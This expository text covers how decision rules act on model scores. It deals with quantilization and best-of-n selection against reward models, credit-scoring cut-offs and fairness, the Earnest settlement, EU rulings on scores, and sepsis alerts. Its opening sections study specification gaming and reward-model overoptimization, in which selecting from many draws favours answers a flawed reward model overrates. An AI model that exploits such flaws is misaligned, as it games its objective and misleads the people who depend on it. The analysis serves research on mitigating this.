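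In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization when people know only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is limited. Any other rule that uses the score raises some action's probability the most, and all the hidden cost could lie in that action.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 2% of the human's plans are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose a disastrous plan 20% of the time. The guarantee also requires that c(a) is never negative. If the score leaves out large benefits as well as large harms, and the two cancel out in the human's behaviour, the top tenth might contain only the harms. Carey shows that the quantilizer then has no guarantee.

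A quantilizer's limit on risk can weaken when it makes repeated choices. With q = 0.1, it can make one unusual trade ten times as likely as a human would, but it can make a particular sequence of three trades 1,000 times as likely and a sequence of six a million times as likely. The factor of ten still holds if the harm comes from single trades and simply adds up, but the limit soon gives little protection if crashing the market takes a whole series of ordinary-looking trades. An engineer could instead apply the rule once to complete plans, but would then need a trusted distribution over them.

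Experiments have given quantilizers mixed support. Carey tested them on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited these differences, and the quantilizers did better than they did in all three. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one, a task where a simulated robot hops forward. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

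### Best-of-n selection

Training a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion published by Forethought. The forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to sample several actions from the base distribution and take the best. AI developers already do this with language models and call it best-of-n.

The language model writes n answers to the same request. A reward model, usually a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores each answer, and the software returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is part of the decision layer, like the classifier that checks a coding agent's commands.

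Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. If the language model gives that answer with probability p, it appears among the draws with probability at most np. Selection therefore makes a harmful answer at most n times as likely, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n and gives only weak protection when n is large.

Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct and nearly all the rest are ordinary mistakes, which the reward model always scores below correct answers. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that the reward model scores above everything else.

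| Answers drawn (n) | Correct answer returned | Overrated wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Ten draws are almost certain to include a correct answer, so further draws mainly add chances of finding the overrated one. A test of the reward model on typical answers would probably miss the flaw, since it affects only one answer in 1,000.

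Researchers measure how far selection moves a system away from its language model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the answers returned, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniform position, while the best of n has density nu^(n−1). The divergence is then the average of ln(nu^(n−1)) over the answers returned, which is ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] is −1/n for the best of n draws,

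KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the highest-scoring of n answers shifts a model's output distribution away from the original, and the standard formula for the size of that shift, measured as KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.4 for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. For years many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many answers are drawn. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws, as with long texts.

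### What happens as n grows

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those for best-of-n, and checked the gold reward of the answers selected. It rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, the gain over a single draw followed

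gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If quality peaked at ten draws, for example, selection would have lost all its benefit by about 740. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

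They attribute the two terms to different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores, as in the optimizer's curse, makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score. But if the noise is normal and independent of quality, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this noise cannot explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the quality of the answers chosen with them fell more slowly.

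Newer models show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used an open reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers per problem. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Both models stayed the same throughout, so the extra answers caused the whole decline.

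Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, even when the reward model's average error on typical answers is small. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under common assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single turning point makes the best n fairly easy to find, but their method needs some answers whose true quality is known.

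How far selection can usefully go depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further selection has nothing reliable to work with. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 answers per request, again with a large reward model in place of people. A straight line in √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the main result that returns diminish steeply. Increasing M 500-fold, from one end of their range to the other, raises √log M by only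 40%.

### Repairing the rule or the score

Developers can keep the reward model and change how they use it. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems was still 81.1% at 512 draws. On the harder tasks, which the network had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while choosing by familiarity alone reached 22.1%.

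Huang and colleagues also penalise unusual answers, using a rule whose performance provably does not decline as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead judges methods by how often people would prefer the chosen answer to another one, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. On that measure, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, and Huang and colleagues' rule can be much worse. Large values of n still do harm, but Sriraman and Block prevent this with a different penalty.

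The other fix is to improve the score. If the score were exact, picking the highest-scoring answer would do no harm, and more draws could only help. In the invented example, a reward model that scored the overrated answers as wrong would raise the correct rate at 1,000 draws to almost 100%. With a single draw, the reward model's flaw has no effect because there is nothing to select. The decline in the correct rate therefore requires both a flawed score and a rule that picks the highest score from many draws.

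*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends this reasoning to far more capable systems with a fixed objective that leaves out part of what people want. It identifies conditions under which pursuing such an objective very competently leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as stopping at ten draws does in the table.

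## Loan cut-offs and automatic refusals in credit scoring

A typical consumer lender first applies eligibility rules and refuses anyone who lacks, say, a minimum income or a local address. A model then scores the remaining applicants. The lender compares each score with a cut-off and sets an interest rate for applicants above it, usually lower for better scores. In some firms, an employee can still change the outcome. The model does only the scoring, so the eligibility rules, the cut-off, the interest rate and the manual override all belong to the decision layer.

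These steps affect one another. Someone who fails an eligibility rule never gets a score, so a more accurate model cannot help them. The price in turn affects the cut-off. An employee with override power can reverse the outcome of the earlier steps, whether that outcome was good or bad.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check their systems for discrimination. When a check finds a disparity, the compliance team can recommend a fairer model, but the business side makes the final decision on whether the change is worth its cost. One engineer said an executive could ignore the advice and accept the legal risk.

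### How a correct score can leave borrowers worse off

The cost formula for a cut-off counts only what the lender gains and loses. A default also hurts the borrower, whose credit score falls and who then finds it harder to borrow again. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out what this means for whole groups of applicants. In their main example, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, and the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Let ρ be the applicant's probability of repaying, and count the lender's profit on a repaid loan as 1. Then

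borrower's expected change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

lender's expected profit = ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

The borrower breaks even at a repayment probability of ρ = 2/3 and the lender at ρ = 0.8. Above 80%, a loan benefits both on average. Between 67% and 80%, it still helps the borrower but loses the lender money. Below 67%, it hurts both, and an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 points.

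In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 40 have a 50% chance and 20 have a 30% chance. The lender knows these probabilities exactly.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts | Loans | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 70% | 40 | +12 | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | −3 | −60 |
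| 30% | 100 | −19.5 | −110 |

Every row uses the same correct predictions, so the cut-off alone determines whether the group gains or loses. A strict cut-off denies some people a loan that would probably have helped them. Loosening it gives loans to more people who will probably default, until their losses outweigh everyone else's gains.

A lender that maximises profit would choose the first row. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's average score if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower needs to avoid an expected fall in score. This condition is usually plausible, because a lender risks the whole loan to earn the interest. It can fail where interest is very high or the lender can seize good collateral. If a default cost the lender slightly less than a repaid loan earned, the lender would profit from lending to everyone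 with an even chance of repaying, and the group's average would fall by three points.

The model's 75 and 150 points are assumptions rather than measurements. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score. A refused application can lower a score, though by much less than a default. Refused applicants also go without whatever they wanted the money for. In the model, that harm appears only as a widening gap between groups, when one group gets more of the loans that raise scores.

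### Fairness constraints on the cut-off

Two common proposals for fairer lending constrain the cut-off. Demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among applicants who would repay. Under either rule, the lender still maximises profit within the constraint, usually by setting a different cut-off for each group.

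Suppose the lender in the example also serves a second group, in which 80% of applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, it accepts 80% of the second group and 20% of the first. Under demographic parity, it must accept the same share of each group. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable rate is 40%, and the first group's average score rises by 12 points, instead of 10.5 without the constraint. If the second group is nine times as large, turning away its good customers costs too much, so the lender accepts 80% of both groups, and the first group's average score falls by three points.

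The same constraint therefore helps or harms the first group depending on the size of the second. Liu and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in general, and that equal opportunity can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. They find cases where equal opportunity makes a lender accept fewer people from that group than it would with no constraint.

They then tested the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. The lender then needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so even a much lower cut-off excluded the applicants whom a loan would probably hurt.

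If a lender's scores systematically underestimate how likely members of a disadvantaged group are to repay, the lender gives loans to too few of them. A constraint that pushes it to lend to more of them is then less likely to result in too many loans. A cut-off rule that would be harmful with accurate scores may therefore compensate for these errors.

Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the outcome directly. The lender would decide how much profit to give up, then choose the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. In the table, a lender willing to give up 10 units of profit could use the 70% cut-off, which produces the largest possible improvement. This method requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which few lenders have had reason to make. Separate cut-offs by race or sex may also be illegal in the United States, whatever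 their effect.

### When leniency pays the lender back

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use nearly the same model to study what happens to the lender when its applicants come back. They show that a more lenient cut-off for a disadvantaged group may not reduce the lender's profit, because the lender's decisions change how likely applicants are to repay next time. On past data alone, such a cut-off always appears to reduce profit.

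Consider an applicant with exactly an 80% chance of repaying, on whom the lender expects to make nothing. If she repays, her score rises, and suppose that her chance of repaying the next loan is 85%. The lender can expect to earn 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on that loan. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Accepting her now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in future business. In general,

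future value of accepting at the margin = L × (ρ⁺ − t)

where L is the loss on a default, ρ⁺ is the chance of repayment after a successful loan and t is the lender's break-even point. The value is positive whenever repayment improves an applicant's prospects. A lender that looks one loan ahead should set its cut-off slightly below 80%.

The size of the effect depends on how much repayment raises a borrower's score. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same US credit data, with a lender losing five times as much on a default as it gained on a repayment. On past data, the most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was a score of about 655. With the 75-point and 150-point changes from the earlier study, a lender that set this cut-off anywhere from about 580 to 655 could have found a more lenient policy that benefited either itself or the worse-off group in the later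 round without harming the other. When repayment added 150 points, that range extended down to about 550. The cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600.

Those results used a fairness goal that lowers the refusal rate of the worse-off group without raising anyone else's. The result was different when the goal was to equalise refusal rates, which a lender can also do by refusing more white applicants. In the simulation, the cut-off for white applicants then rose from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more business from this larger group than it gained in future business, and it did best in the later round by ignoring fairness.

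The comparison makes leniency look somewhat better than it is, because it counts the lender's losses only in the later round. The extra loans in the first round cost the lender very little if the cut-off is near the break-even point, but the cost grows as the cut-off falls, and a drop of 75 points is large. The simulation also took 50 points off the score of every applicant the lender refused, which makes a loan look better for borrowers. Under that assumption, an applicant does better with a loan if the chance of repayment is above 44%, compared with two-thirds in the original model.

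A lender that measures success by accuracy, counting every wrongful refusal as an error, can record an improvement when its policy harms applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and a default still lowers it by 150 points. A more lenient policy then made Black applicants less likely to repay, but the lender's accuracy improved because borrowers who had defaulted were easy to refuse correctly.

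### Earnest

Theorists study the cut-off more than any other part of lending, but the steps around it can do as much harm. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the student loan company Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged faults at almost every stage of the company's procedure. Earnest denied them and the case settled without a trial, so the faults described below remain allegations.

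According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the legal text of the settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest screened applications in three stages, which it called prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. The first two included "Knockout Rules", conditions that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. Until June 2023, one of these rules refused every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder (a permanent resident). It applied at the prescreen stage, before the person had submitted a full application and without any assessment of whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. If so, the fault lay entirely in the decision layer, because the rule did not use a score.

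The alleged faults in manual overrides were also in the decision layer. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation. In practice, the office said, ordinary underwriters could change both approvals and interest rates until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to weigh them and no procedure for recording their reasons. An underwriter could give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm, even if the score implied a higher rate. A single adjustment could move an application across the threshold, and some applicants with similar finances received different decisions.

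Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default. The office said that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant with sound finances could get a worse score because other people from the same college had defaulted. Changing the cut-off would not have stopped the rate from affecting applicants' scores.

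The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If underwriters had made those decisions inconsistently, the model would have learned the inconsistencies. A fault that begins in the decision layer can then end up in the model, and stopping the overrides would no longer remove it.

US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but Earnest's employees had to choose these from a drop-down menu that lacked several of the factors in the models, including the cohort default rate. When the right reason was missing, they picked another, so an applicant could receive a false explanation even when the decision was correct.

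The settlement requires Earnest to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate, a college's rank and the immigration rule. It also bars future models from reproducing the immigration rule. This addresses the risk that a model will reproduce faults in the decision layer. The company must set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms, control manual overrides, give accurate reasons for refusals and report to the office each year for three years after an initial review. It must check its models and its knockout rules separately for discrimination. For every application, it must also record what the model predicted and how the company used that prediction, so that someone can later tell whether the prediction or its use led to a refusal.

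The legal basis for such cases has since narrowed. The office acted under state consumer-protection law, but parts of its case relied on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and on disparate impact, which covers rules that disadvantage a protected group without mentioning it. Black and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, although courts have consistently held that the Act itself covers it.

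### When the model is the problem

At another lender, the evidence points to the score as the source of disparity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions, so human overrides could not have caused any disparity.

The audit compared how profitable loans to different groups turned out to be. If a lender prices risk correctly, each group should yield about the same return. A group that yields more has probably paid too much for its level of risk. Comparing default rates could mislead. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%. A group whose accepted members mostly have a 2% risk will default less often than one whose members mostly have an 8% risk, even though the lender applied the same cut-off to both.

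Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore received relatively favourable prices. Many critics of automated lending would expect the opposite for race. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so its pricing policy did not explain the gaps.

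Coots and colleagues traced the gaps in part to miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same applicant data, which excluded race and gender. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Among borrowers whom the platform charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This indirect evidence makes it likely that the original score had the same errors.

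When the researchers added race and gender to their substitute model, its predictions matched the observed default rates in every group. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender comparing models by AUC would have seen almost no difference. Some lenders do compare models this way, and Black and colleagues heard of modelling teams that rejected fairer models because they performed very slightly worse.

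With the corrected scores, the platform would have approved three percentage points fewer Black applicants and 1.5 points more women. The Black applicants it accepted would have paid 0.8 points more interest on average. US law bars lenders from using race or gender in a credit decision, so it forbids this correction. Adjusting prices or cut-offs for each group would raise the same legal problem, so the platform cannot simply fix the model's error in the decision layer.

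The audit's main test covers the price of loans that the platform made, so it would miss a rule that wrongly refused applicants, such as Earnest's alleged immigration rule. The researchers also had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, which may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were.

### Scores and decisions from a language model

A language model can handle several steps of lending at once, reading an application and returning both a decision and an interest rate. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote fictitious applications with no demographic details and made six versions of each, identical except for a name that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For each version, the model had to approve or refuse the loan and choose one of five interest-rate tiers.

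Both measurements are necessary because a disparity can appear in one but not the other. A model might give one group slightly worse interest rates while approving everyone, so approval rates would be equal. Or a difference too small to matter in the price could move borderline applicants from approval to refusal.

The researchers tested two models, Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 loan applications under five sets of instructions. They found no consistent difference in loan price between the groups. In every condition, the lowest group approval rate was at least 85% of the highest, above the 80% that US regulators use as a warning threshold in employment. With so few applications, the test could easily have missed a small disparity.

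The clearest effect was in hiring, where another model, Sonnet, gave candidates with white male names slightly lower scores. It was also less likely to advance them, at 50% compared with 65% for candidates with Black female names.

An earlier draft of the study reported substantial disparities because of a statistical mistake. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of the same request, but six random numbers tend to spread further apart than two. The draft found a ratio of about 2.4 between the two gaps, when normally distributed noise with no discrimination would give 2.25.

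*AgentFairBench* separates scores from decisions, but it does not fully separate the model from the decision layer. The same model produces both the score and the decision in a single response, and the "scaffold" conditions only add instructions to the prompt, without giving the model any tools. A lender that wanted to know whether its own rules added to a disparity would have to apply its real cut-off to the model's tiers and compare the groups before and after.

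### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another follows it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells scores to banks and other businesses but grants no loans. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the applicant's score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

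The dispute was about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract.

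The Court relied on a German court's account that banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. It also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how the score worked. The agency did know, but it could reply that it had made no decision. In the formula action = d(f(x), c), the bank's rule d was so mechanical that the Court held the agency, which supplied f(x), responsible for the result.

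Critics object that the agency only supplies a probability, and the bank decides what to do with it. One bank may approve an applicant with an 80% chance of repayment while another refuses, and the agency sets neither bank's cut-off. Under the ruling, the agency's legal duties depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may be unable to observe or control. The Court gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a bank that refuses two-thirds of low scorers. The ruling may also draw attention away from the bank, which is the only party that can explain why its cut-off is 80% rather than 75%.

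These objections accurately describe how lending works. The ruling is easier to defend as a way of deciding who must answer to the applicant, because without it the scoring company and the bank could each say the other was responsible. The ruling does not excuse the bank, whose own refusal may still fall under Article 22 if no person genuinely considers the case.

The Court went further in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If an agency claims that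 the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Explaining how the outcome could have changed requires the cut-off as well as the score, since a higher income helps a refused customer only if it moves her score past the cut-off.

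## Clinical alerts

A lender usually scores an application once, but a hospital may score the same patient every 15 minutes for a week, and any of those scores can set off a warning. Many of these models look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so a warning a few hours ahead could be valuable if it reaches someone who can act on it and doesn't arrive among dozens of unnecessary ones.

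### What happens after the score

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, supplies a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. It can't calculate this threshold directly from how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, because the scores aren't probabilities. A score of 60, for example, does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The hospital first has to find out from its own records how often patients with a given score develop sepsis.

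A patient scored every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to cross the alert threshold. Frequent scoring can catch a sudden decline sooner, but it also makes passing changes, such as a fast pulse after a walk, more likely to trigger an alert. Many hospitals therefore silence the alert for some hours after it fires.

The hospital also decides whether the alert goes to a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist or a special team. An interruptive alert opens a window that the user must deal with before continuing. A non-interruptive one adds a flag to the record or a line to a dashboard, where a busy person may overlook it. Of 44 studies in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review of models in actual use, half used non-interruptive alerts and 41% used interruptive ones. The alert can also come with an order set, a prepared list of tests or treatments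 that a clinician can request with a few clicks.

Any of these choices can change what clinicians do, even when the model stays the same. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial covering 596 clinical encounters, used one statistical model to identify patients at high risk of a suicide attempt. Some clinicians got a pop-up and others a non-interruptive notice. The pop-up prompted significantly more face-to-face risk assessments. The trial did not establish whether these assessments prevented any suicide attempts. If a hospital used pop-ups for every risk, clinicians would soon start closing them without reading them.

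### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on their own hospital's records. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they examined 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

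Epic replied that these results depended on the threshold the researchers had chosen, a score of 6. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that this threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net". Epic said attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms, and each hospital has to find its own balance for each type of user.

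A hospital that gets too many alerts from Epic's sepsis model can raise the alert threshold. In the Michigan data, however, a threshold above 6 would have missed at least as many cases, and a lower one would have flagged even more patients. The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. The model's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan result was not an exception, since a later review of external tests found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

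Epic's better argument was that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. The share of all sepsis cases detected does not measure that benefit. The company said the model would probably have identified 183 such patients in the Michigan data. But to find them, the hospital would have had to check nearly 7,000 flagged hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. The choice of definition can change the results considerably. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions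 of sepsis.

An alert can also be correct but too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version in two public emergency departments in Houston, again with a threshold of 6. In half of the 2,253 visits that had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Moving the threshold would not correct that, so the weakness of the first version was mainly in the model, although the threshold determined whether it showed up as missed cases or needless alerts.

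### Counting patients or counting predictions

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version did better in all four systems and at every threshold.

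The sepsis model's measured performance depends on what counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. When they counted each hospitalisation once, the AUC was 0.86, and the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that were correct) was 14.5% at a threshold of 25. When they judged each prediction separately throughout each stay, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24 with the same model, patients and threshold.

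In a hypothetical example, a hospital checks two patients' scores every hour. One patient never develops sepsis but scores above the threshold for 30 hours in a row. The other develops sepsis 20 hours after admission and scores above the threshold from hour 4 through hour 19.

| Method of counting | Patient without sepsis | Patient with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stay once | 1 false | 1 true | 50% |
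| Each hour, if sepsis may start at any later time | 30 false | 16 true | 35% |
| Each hour, if sepsis must start within 8 hours | 30 false | 8 true, 8 false | 17% |
| As above, with alerts silenced for 8 hours after each one | 4 false | 1 true, 1 false | 17% |

Counting by the hour gives more weight to a patient without sepsis whose score stays high for a long time. Under the eight-hour limit, the second patient's early warnings count as false alarms. The AUC also falls, because it is harder to predict when a patient will become ill than who will. When each stay counts once, the model only has to give patients with sepsis higher peak scores than other patients. Counting by the hour means it must also score the hours just before sepsis higher than earlier hours in the same patient's stay.

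Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating the model by stay also makes it look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, the method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms, but clinicians don't know when those eight hours begin. For a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. These patients stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was less time for a false alarm.

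Other tests found a much smaller drop in AUC. It fell from 0.89 to 0.84 in the study by Dutta and colleagues, and from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86 at Wong and colleagues' four sites. Both groups used versions trained on local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version, which may explain part of the difference. They also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results.

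Positive predictive value falls more consistently, largely because of the time limit. At Wong and colleagues' sites, sepsis followed 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold within four hours and 3% to 5% within 12 hours. When it could follow at any time before the end of the stay, the range was 13% to 26%, the same as when the researchers counted each stay once. In Houston, 7.6% of the first version's alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% were correct if it could occur at any time during the visit, even before the alert.

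The right count depends on what staff are expected to do in response to the alert. A warning ten hours before sepsis begins counts as false under an eight-hour limit, but it may be a good reason to put someone on a watch list. For that purpose, Wong and colleagues' figures imply four to eight alerts per case. If a nurse is instead expected to stop other work and assess the patient for sepsis that is about to begin, the shorter limit gives a more realistic estimate of the burden.

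### Silencing, local thresholds and alert fatigue

In the invented example, silencing reduces 46 alerts to six but leaves the share of correct alerts almost unchanged. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at their four sites, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Silencing can also hide an alert that staff need. Suppose a brief fever sets off an alert at hour 11, and the software stays silent until hour 19. If the patient begins to deteriorate at hour 13 and develops sepsis at hour 20, staff get one hour of renewed warning instead of seven. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence on their Boston data, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed the later alerts. The simulation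 may exaggerate the danger, because in a real hospital the first alert might have led staff to watch the patient more closely.

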